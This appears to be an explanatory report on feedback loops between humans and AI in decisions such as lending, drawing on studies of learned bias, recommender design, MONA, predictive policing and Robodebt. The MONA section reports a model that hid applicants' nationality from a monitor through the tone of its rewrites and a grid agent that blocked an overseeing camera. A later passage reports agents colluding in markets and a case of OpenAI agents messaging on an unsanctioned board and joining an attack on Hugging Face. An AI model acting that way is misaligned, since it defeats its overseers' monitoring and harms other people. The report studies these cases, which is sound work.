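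Glickman and Sharot repeated the whole sequence with people in place of the AI. People who had studied the first group's answers answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group, and those who then worked with *their* answers didn't become more biased. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about who was answering:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad", first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
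|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | A person | No clear trend (51% on average) | 11% |

So the AI's influence came partly from its more biased answers and partly from being labelled an AI. The label especially affected whether people gave way in a disagreement. Deferring to the AI led people to learn a bias here, but it isn't necessarily irrational, since they may reasonably expect an AI to be better at such a task.

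Glickman and Sharot ran the sequence only once. They didn't train a second classifier on the answers of the people whose judgments had shifted, so the experiment shows each step of a feedback loop but not how much the bias would grow over many rounds. They also didn't test whether people kept the bias afterwards.

They did find the same learning in other tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average, and people who worked with it went from overestimating by 0.6 points to 2.7. That increase is only about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias, though the effect was larger in a follow-up where people worked with the biased algorithm alone. Their average error didn't get worse (14.7 points, against 15.0 before), so someone who checked only the size of their errors would have missed the change. Participants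 also thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally.

In another experiment, people looked at photographs of six people and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this twice, and in between some of them saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, for only a second and a half at a time. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. This group chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

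The question has no strictly right answer, but White men made up a far larger share of the people in the pictures than of the profession. In the United States, for example, men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared bias

If an officer nearly always agrees with a bank's model, that doesn't show that their decisions are right, because the two also agree when both are wrong.

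Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 loans, and the loan officer supervising it would be wrong about 10 if he judged them alone. If their errors are independent, he can catch 18 of the model's 20 mistakes. He will also object wrongly to eight of its correct decisions, so the two agree on 74 loans. Now suppose he shares the model's bias, so that all ten of his errors are among its 20. They agree on 90 loans, but he can catch only ten of the model's mistakes. His own accuracy is 90% in both cases. The bank would see fewer disagreements and no wrong objections, and might conclude that supervision had improved.

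Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, mention correlated errors as one risk of making human and machine capabilities depend on each other. The experiments on faces and tissue samples show how such errors can arise. A loan officer whose errors are at first independent of the model's may learn its bias while supervising it, and so object less and less. To detect this, the bank needs a standard that neither side has influenced, such as actual repayments or the judgement of someone who hasn't worked with the model.

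### Which remedies have worked?

A common suggestion is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. This keeps the advice on a case from affecting their first judgement of it, but what they learned from earlier cases can still affect that judgement. The people judging faces answered first on every trial and still drifted by about ten points. Recording first answers does, however, let the bank check whether its officer's first answers are moving towards the model's over time.

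Practicing without the AI first didn't stop people from following its bad advice either. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, half of the participants classified 40 tissue samples alone before they received any advice. They misclassified 7% of the samples that the AI would later get wrong. Once they had its advice, they misclassified 37%, about the same as people who had started with the AI.

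Warnings worked better in 2026 experiments by Vicente and Matute. In the first, they told some people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the second, they used a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The error rates are for the samples where the AI's advice was wrong, and those for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

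| Experiment and message | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| First: no message | 29% | 19% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |

The warnings in the first experiment didn't make people reject good advice, since error rates on the other samples were similar in all groups. Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the AI's errors than its accuracy, but the groups who read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" didn't differ significantly from each other. The groups in the first experiment also didn't differ significantly once the AI was off. Warnings didn't clearly change how people classified the ambiguous samples in either of the first two experiments. A third experiment added people who never had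 the AI's advice, and they made fewer errors than those who had both the advice and a warning.

Knowing how often an AI is wrong is also not enough to keep people from following its bad advice. In the first experiment, the people who received no message gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% on average against a true rate of 17%, but they followed its bad advice the most. They would have needed to know which samples it got wrong. A bank could apply this by telling its officer that the model underrates people returning from parental leave, instead of that it is 84% accurate, although these experiments didn't test such a specific warning.

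Training people to notice their own biases has less support. In the hiring experiment, people who took the implicit association test before screening résumés chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the difference may be due to chance.

Advice that opposes a person's bias looks more promising, given the results with partisan assistants. But an employer would have to know which way each person leans to choose an assistant that leans the other way, and the people such an assistant helped most might be reluctant to use it.

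Correcting the AI's bias also helps people's own judgment, because they learn from accurate advice as well as from biased advice. When people estimated moving dots with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. In a follow-up where Glickman and Sharot had people work only with the accurate algorithm, the improvement was 3.6 points and grew over time. Unlike the researchers, who knew the right answer for every display, the bank doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so it may have trouble telling whether its officers are learning from an accurate model or a biased one.

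## What happens when one side is short-sighted?

A bank waits years to learn whether a loan was good, so its decisions depend partly on how much weight the human and the AI each give to events that far ahead. Either can be short-sighted. When only one is, the result depends on whose time horizon governs the decision.

### Whose horizon governs?

A *discount factor* is a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's value for each step of delay, so a payoff of *x* that arrives after *n* steps is worth γⁿ × *x* now. Delay makes no difference when the factor is 1, and only the present step counts when it is 0.

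Suppose option A pays 10 now and option B pays 30 after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.7, B is worth 0.7⁵ × 30, or about 5, so A is better. With a factor of 0.9, B is worth about 17.7, so B is better. The preference switches at about 0.8. Two sides with different discount factors can therefore choose differently even when they agree on every fact about the options.

If one side has final authority, the choice depends on that side's discount factor. If both sides must agree to B and A happens otherwise, the short-sighted side will block B. If they share the decision equally, the result depends on what they average. Averaging their valuations makes B worth 11.4, more than A. Averaging their discount factors gives 0.8 and makes B worth 9.8, less than A.

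It also matters when each side has authority. Suppose either side can abandon B along the way and take the 10 instead. The side with a factor of 0.7 would do so at the start or after one step. After two steps, B is only three steps away and worth 10.3 to that side, so it would continue toward B. The far-sighted side therefore needs authority only for the first two steps.

### Near-sighted people and far-sighted machines

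In *Augmented Humanity*, Bryant (2021) argues that people are often near-sighted, slow and insensitive to small changes, while machines are increasingly far-sighted, fast and oversensitive. When the two work together without good supervision, he expects one of two failures. In *convergence*, one side's way of working takes over. In *divergence*, the two sides grow more different, and the joint system is near-sighted and far-sighted, or slow and fast, at the same time.

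The two sides look different distances ahead, run at different speeds and react to changes of different sizes. Bryant uses several terms for these differences, such as "ambiopia", from a medical word for double vision.

Suppose the bank's software rescores every borrower each night and sends an alert when a score moves by two points, while the officer reviews accounts once a quarter. The two have diverged, and by the time he opens a file, it may hold forty alerts, most of them unimportant. The bank converges on his way of working if he switches the alerts off, or on the software's if it lets the software cut credit limits overnight without him.

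Bryant describes a clinician who overrides an expert system's advice. She may come away more confident in herself and less trusting of the system, while the system records the override as an error and might flag her as a risk. Their next decision together will be harder, whether or not she was right about the patient.

His remedy is joint supervision, in which people and machines monitor each other and adjust how much each side contributes to suit the task. When a teacher marks online assignments, for example, software can check that each is on time and the student's own work, while the teacher reads it closely. A passenger in a self-driving car can reasonably leave almost everything to the machine. A short view is often enough for a stable, recurring problem, so neither a short view nor a long one is wrong in itself.

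Bryant also warns that the usual corrections can backfire. Schools and employers train people to look further and gather more information, and people keep doing so after a machine has taken over that job. A thorough loan officer might ask for six more documents when the software already has more information than it needs, and the bank would spend three weeks on a $2,000 loan.

Bryant calls his work "largely conceptual and prospective" and says it still needs empirical testing. Joint supervision also needs a rule for who decides when the two sides disagree, for example when the clinician wants the system turned down but the system's records suggest that she is the problem.

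A more basic problem with the contrast is that Bryant counts a machine as far-sighted if it gathers a lot of information or searches widely for solutions, which is different from giving weight to later consequences. For example, a program can analyse ten million records and still be designed only to get a user's next click.

### Recommenders that learn from impulses

Many online platforms choose what to show people by predicting what will keep them watching or clicking. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can harm users even if the platform wants only to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

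Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the second self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while that self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
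- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the user visits at all, the average session length and its value to the user are

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

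value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user gets nothing from the items and loses *W* on each one. The forward-looking self anticipates the overrun, so the user stays away if the total value would be negative.

The table works this out for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average session (items) | Value to the user |
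|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third, although one change made the user better off and the other worse off. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest exactly at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

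Removing everything moreish would be a mistake too, because such content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The value of a visit then rises from 2.5 at *p* = 0 to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, but falls to zero at about *p* = 0.86. Session length keeps rising over the same range, from 5 items to 6 and then to almost 11. Longer sessions therefore indicate a more valuable visit only up to a point, and session length alone doesn't reveal where that point is.

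This recommender doesn't fit Bryant's contrast. It is fast and searches an enormous range of content, but its success is measured only within the session. It also learns from the user's behaviour, which partly reflects the impulsive self, so the user and the recommender can both end up serving the user's most short-sighted impulses. The impulsive self acts first, even though the user has final authority and can close the app at any moment.

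Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory and do not measure any real platform. They cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These findings fit the model, but they would also fit a platform that knowingly trades its users' welfare for advertising revenue. The prediction that people eventually quit also assumes that they correctly estimate what a visit is worth. Someone who overestimates it could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

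The model suggests that platforms need some evidence besides behaviour during the session, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount could help. For example, if the bank's app offers extra credit with one tap, the number of taps is weak evidence of whether the credit helped. The bank could ask a few hundred borrowers six months later whether they were glad they took it.

### Making an AI short-sighted on purpose

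A longer horizon doesn't help if the AI uses it to pursue the wrong goal. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers wouldn't want. Some hacks need several steps, where an early action that nobody objects to makes a later one possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits early actions with the later rewards they lead to.

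*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, proposes removing that credit. At each step, the AI learns to maximise only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This amounts to giving the AI a discount factor of 0 and leaving the foresight to the overseer.

In the example with options A and B, the overseer's horizon determines the choice, even though the AI takes every action. On its own, the AI would assign no value to starting B. An overseer with a discount factor of 0.9 would give the first step towards B an approval worth 17.7, and the AI would choose B. An overseer with a factor of 0.7 would give that step only 5, and the AI would choose A.

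In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by passing nationality through the rewrite.

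With ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it incurred almost no penalties from the monitor. It conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewrite. In one example, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the AI wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned of "very little disposable income".

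To check that nationality was driving the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities on the applications but kept the answers that counted as correct. The ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. Both had received the same rewards and penalties, but MONA gave the rewriting step no credit for the success of the later decision, so the model had no incentive to slip a hint into the text.

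The monitor may have mattered less than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to hide information, but not that the penalty caused it to do so.

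MONA's main drawback is that the AI won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who took it for a blunder wouldn't have approved it. Because of this drawback, and because the systems of early 2025 posed limited risks, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for those systems, but proposed it for later ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

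How much worse a short-sighted agent performs also depends on how well its overseer foresees the results of its actions. In a simple grid puzzle, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. An agent that optimised many steps ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. An agent that optimised only one step ahead, guided by accurate approval from the overseer, pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a horizon long enough for that and too short for it to learn to block the camera.

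MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering answers, and the AI still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. Programs gave the approvals in these experiments, so the results don't show how well a human overseer would judge the long-term value of each step.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

People learn to judge long-term value partly from how earlier decisions turned out, which is hard when the outcome comes late and several decisions contributed to it. A loan that defaults after two years may have gone to the wrong person, or it may have been too large. If one program scores applicants and another sets the loan size, the loan officer has to work out which program to trust less.

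Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. They analysed data from 26 people, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. The final score appeared at the end of each game.

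Neither adviser was fully reliable. The defence adviser tended to send aircraft immediately and together, but players scored better when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks affected scores less. But after a bad game, many players kept their pattern of defence and switched from attacking early to attacking late. They did this much less often after a good game (*p* = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, for their losses.

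Parakh and Feigh inferred this blame from how people played. After each game they also asked players how far they trusted each adviser and whether it had made mistakes, but they haven't analysed the answers. They suggest that a player who lost might have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. Delaying for that reason would still be a poor correction, but it wouldn't mean the player had blamed the wrong adviser.

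The study also can't show that the delay caused the problem, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision, although players could see a running score during the game. The difficulty changed from one game to the next, so a low score partly reflected a harder game. The "best" strategy was the one that had scored highest in these games, and nobody had proved it was optimal.

Severe losses seemed to affect players more broadly. After scores of −4 or worse, they moved towards more cautious strategies than after scores of +4 or better (*p* = 0.043). Cut-offs of −1 and +1 showed no clear difference. This reaction to severe losses resembles the behaviour of the human in Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation, who gives more weight to recent outcomes.

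Parakh and Feigh recommend showing people how much each decision contributed to the result. At the bank, a report on a defaulted loan could estimate whether the borrower would have repaid a smaller loan. The officer would then know whether to distrust the scoring program or the program that sets the loan amount. However, the estimate would come from a model that might be wrong.

### Showing consequences before approval

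Another approach is to show people the likely consequences before they decide. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, point out that people who supervise AI agents usually approve one action at a time without seeing where it leads. An agent may have compared many possible sequences of actions, but the person sees only the one it proposes. He and Lim suggest "simulation-in-the-loop", in which the agent simulates several sequences and shows the person the results first.

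In the paper's example, an agent books a trip with a one-hour connection, and the user approves it because it is cheap. With simulation, the agent would also report a 30% risk of delay and offer a later flight that costs $50 more and has no such risk. The user could then work out that the later flight is worth the extra $50 if a delay would cost them more than about $167. The agent could also suggest a flight to a different airport, which might not have occurred to the user.

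This would weaken but not remove the agent's dominance over which options the user considers, because the agent still selects which futures to show and estimates the risks. If it doesn't mention that the last train may have left by the time the later flight lands, the user may become more confident without being better informed.

He and Lim haven't tested the idea in an experiment, and they acknowledge that the simulations may be unreliable. Language models can invent details, overlook dependencies or overestimate how well a plan will go. Errors become more likely as the simulation looks further ahead. If each simulated step has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five steps of a plan will be right only 59% of the time. Showing more alternatives or more detail can also overwhelm the user. A bank would have to decide whether one forecast for the next year would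 help its officer more than twenty forecasts for the next ten years.

Using the approvals to train the company's agent also conflicts with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model completed the decision, and approval for the rewritten application depended on that simulated result. The hidden hints about nationality came back because they improved the result. So a bank could show its officer simulated repayments to help him decide on a loan, but training the software on his approvals could reward it for any trick that makes the simulation come out well.

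## Why can automation without supervision run to extremes?

In the last of the bank's five arrangements, nobody checks the software, so nothing stops a small error from becoming a large one. An error can multiply each time a process runs, or produce data that seem to confirm it. A group of agents that influence one another can also switch states abruptly. Even an error that never grows can do enormous harm if a program repeats it often enough.

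### Two programs and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a classic but out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explained how this happened. The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were evidently using programs that set each price from the other. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made its copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

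0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27%. The multipliers fit the prices Eisen recorded. Starting from $1,730,045.91, they give bordeebook a price two rounds later that is within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 he saw. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At this rate, a book that starts at $135 gets there in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

Each rule makes some sense alone. The seller profnath presumably wanted the cheapest new copy on offer. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. But neither program had an upper limit on price.

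Eisen also explains that prices spiral upward like this when the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If the product is exactly 1, prices stay where they start, and if it is less than 1, they shrink. If bordeebook had charged 0.99 times profnath's price, both prices would have fallen by about 1.2% a round and halved every 59 rounds, with nothing to stop them from approaching zero.

On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and Eisen assumes that somebody had finally noticed. Soon afterwards bordeebook's price fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's. Bordeebook's rule apparently hadn't changed, so the spiral could have started again if profnath had gone back to its old rule.

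### How long can a check wait?

An error that grows by 5% a cycle is 1.6 times as large after 10 cycles and about 130 times as large after 100. An error that grows by a factor *g* each cycle becomes *F* times as large after ln *F* / ln *g* cycles, so it doubles in about 14 cycles at 5% growth and in about three at 27%. If the book had started at $135, someone checking its price would have found it at about $710 after a week and about $169,000 after 30 days.

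It therefore makes more sense to measure the time between checks in cycles than in days. Suppose the bank's software bases each customer's credit limit on the previous one, and a coding mistake makes each new limit 5% too high. A customer starts with a limit of $2,000, and an officer reviews the account once a quarter. If the software recalculates limits monthly, the officer finds a limit of $2,315. If it recalculates them nightly, he finds a limit of about $161,000. The error in each cycle is the same size, but with monthly updates he can catch it after three cycles rather than about 90.

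### Patrols that find what they look for

In some loops, the error grows because the system's choices affect the data it uses for later choices. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. The crimes that patrols discover are added to those records, so the software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

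They represented this process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.
3. If it doesn't, the urn stays as it was.

Suppose a patrol would discover a crime on 11% of days in Northside and on 10% of days in Southside. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give Northside 52.4% of them. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, Northside gets that share of the new ones. But once Northside has 52.4% of all the balls, it also gets 52.4% of the patrols, and so 54.8% of the new balls. The ratio of Northside to Southside balls is always 1.1 times as high among the new balls as in the whole urn. Northside's share therefore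 keeps rising until it has nearly all the patrols, although it has only slightly more crime.

When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, chance determines how patrols are split between them in the long run. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one neighbourhood ends up with at least 90% of the patrols. Recorded crime there will then be at least nine times as high as in the other.

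Ensign and colleagues prove that a change to the software's input fixes this. After a discovery, the police draw a second ball and add the new one only if the second ball is the other colour. Suppose Northside has 80% of the balls. It gets 80% of the patrols, but only 20% of its discoveries count, so it gains 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.0176 balls a day on average. Southside gains 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.016. The ratio is 11 to 10 for any mix of balls in the urn, so the patrols settle at the correct 52.4%.

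Residents' crime reports also help, because they come in even from places without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the runaway loop but can't remove it. If residents of both neighbourhoods report crimes at one tenth of the rate at which a daily patrol would discover them, Northside ends up with 63% of the patrols instead of nearly all of them. If residents report crimes as fast as a daily patrol would find them, Northside's share falls to 53.6%, which is still slightly too high.

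The urn model leaves out a good deal, such as the possibility that patrols deter crime. The loop can also happen without software. A police chief who sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last year will make the same mistake. As with the biases that people and AI systems learn from each other, the remedy is evidence that the loop didn't produce. The bank could get it by lending small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays.

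### A population that flips

The policing loop changes gradually, so someone who plotted the patrols every month would see a trend. Some systems may change without such warning. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) adapts a model of magnetism to a mixed population of humans and AI agents. Each human or AI agent has one of two opinions, for example for or against operating on a patient. The average opinion *m* is +1 if everyone is in favour, −1 if everyone is against and 0 if they are evenly split.

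Agents may have a bias of their own, and they influence one another in pairs and in groups of three. The groups of three can mix the two sides, with two humans and an AI or two AIs and a human. When all agents are of one kind, the average opinion in a large population satisfies

*m* = tanh(*Km*² + *Jm* + *h*)

where *h* is the bias, *J* the strength of influence in pairs and *K* the strength of influence in threes. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

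The three-way term makes the change abrupt because its influence depends on *m*². If 55% of agents are in favour, *m* is 0.1 and *m*² is only 0.01, so the term creates almost no pressure to move away from a near-even split. If 95% are in favour, *m* is 0.9 and *m*² is 0.81, and the pressure from such a large majority is enough to sustain it. With no bias and no influence in pairs, opinion stays evenly split until *K* reaches about 2.016. Then *m* jumps to about 0.95, with more than 97% of agents in favour.

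A change in the share of AI agents can have the same effect. Suppose no agent has a bias and pairs have no influence. Every group of three has a strength of 3, except groups of three humans, whose members have no influence on one another. By the model's equations, opinion is evenly split when 29% of the agents are AIs. At 30%, about 95% of all agents are in favour, including 94% of the humans. A hospital that added AI agents one percentage point at a time would see no change in opinion until the share reached 30%, when almost everyone would be in favour.

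Contucci and colleagues also found that stronger influence among the AI agents lowered the share of them needed to displace the humans' opinion, while stronger influence among the humans raised it. When influence was equally strong in every group of three, the share of AI agents made no difference.

Bryant's convergence, in which one side's way of working takes over, could happen suddenly if real teams behaved like this, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The three-way term is a strange description of persuasion, because a positive *K* means that two agents who agree *against* operating push the third towards operating. Contucci and colleagues didn't fit the model to any data. They also point out that it ignores time, and that a medical team in an emergency probably wouldn't have long enough to settle into the stable state that the equations describe. The AI agents in the model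 have no features specific to AI and are simply a group with its own influence strengths. The model shows that a mixed population could tip, but a hospital can't use it to find out whether its own is close to doing so.

### One mistake, hundreds of thousands of times

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied the same faulty calculation to a very large number of people, without any runaway loop. Starting with pilots in 2015, the government compared the incomes welfare recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients declared their income every fortnight, and their benefits depended on it, but an employer's figure might cover a whole year. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, when someone didn't respond or left gaps in the information, the system filled the gaps with a fortnightly average of the employer's figure.

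Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and is out of work for the other half. While she has no income, she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
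| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not assessed | $100 |

The system calculates that she was overpaid by $400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,200, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $5,720.

Averaging would not have harmed someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. But for people who worked part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest, it always moved income into the fortnights when they needed support. The error was therefore a bias in the government's favour, so it didn't average out over many cases.

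The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this could go on for four years. According to its overview chapter, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They asked the recipient for an explanation and, if necessary, the employer for detailed records. From September 2016, the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. Pilots had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with.

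The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off another $1.751 billion. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

However, many people had noticed the problem. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and continued the scheme. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts given the information available, and ministers then cited that report to defend the scheme.

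Whiteford (2021) argues in *Debt by design* that the fault lay in the policy itself rather than in its implementation, and that the government continued with it after learning that it was unlawful. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that software goes wrong for lack of supervision, but it is better evidence that automation lets an organisation make a mistake much faster than individual complaints can correct it. Finding the mistake would have taken little work. If only one in five of the averaged debts had been wrong, an officer who checked 50 of them at random using the old method would have had about one chance in 70,000 of finding no errors. The officer would also have needed the authority to stop the notices.

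The Commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such decisions.

### Do current AI systems behave like this?

The booksellers' programs applied fixed multipliers and had no goal. A current AI system told to maximise profit would have a reason to stop long before $23 million, because nobody buys a book at that price. But prices can also stabilise at too high a level.

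Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them $6, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are the same. When both charge $10, each makes $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 makes $300 that day. If the other shop matches the cut the next morning, each then makes $150 a day. The price cut gains $100 once and loses $50 every day afterwards, so a pricing program that maximizes profit over more than three days does better by leaving the price at $10. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, because the shops avoid competing without agreeing to.

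*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents colluded in simulated markets without being told to. They also divided the markets among themselves. A supervisor who looked only for absurd prices would have no reason to step in at $10.

Lee and colleagues also describe experiments on herding, in which language-model agents changed their choices when they were unsure and other agents seemed highly confident. In other experiments, groups of individually unbiased agents developed strong shared biases, so testing each agent separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

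A standard example from economics shows how much less accurate herding can make a group. Suppose 101 agents bet one after another on a yes-or-no question. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and can see all the earlier bets. An agent tosses a coin if its evidence and the earlier bets are evenly balanced. If the first two agents bet on "yes", the third should do the same even if its own evidence points to "no", because two bets outweigh one piece of evidence. Every later agent is in the same position, so 99 agents' evidence never affects the outcome. Overall, the group settles on the wrong answer about 37% of the time. If the agents had bet without seeing one another's bets, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. To reduce herding in prediction markets run by AI agents, Lee and colleagues suggest delaying when the agents see the overall state of the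 betting.

There is less evidence about what happens when many agents run for a long time without people. Lee and colleagues mention a simulation in which the opinions of 10,000 agents became polarised, but its designers had set the rules and given the agents cooperative goals. Lee and colleagues argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. Their paper calls for such research and summarises other people's experiments only briefly, so it doesn't show how often these effects would appear outside the laboratory.

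METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes a case outside a simulation, in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

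Groups of people also run to extremes without machines. In 1720, shares in Britain's South Sea Company rose from about £130 in January to about £1,000 in the summer, then fell to about £150 by the end of September. The betting example works equally well with 101 people, and the model of Contucci and colleagues produces sudden jumps in a population with no AI agents. Automation can make these patterns faster and easier to repeat, though it isn't their origin. An investor in 1720 had to find a buyer for each sale, whereas the booksellers' programs could raise their prices every day with nobody present.

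### What keeps a loop stable?

Many automated loops never run to extremes. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off when a room gets warm enough, so its output reduces the error instead of adding to it. A loop's stability depends largely on how much of an old error it carries into the next cycle.

Suppose that every time the bank retrains its model, the process adds one new percentage point of error to the refusal rate and also carries over some of the error already there. This is how the total develops from zero, ignoring the fact that a refusal rate can't go above 100%:

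| Old error carried over | Error after 10 cycles | Error after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 6.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 100% | 10.0 points | 100 points |
| 105% | 12.6 points | 2,610 points |

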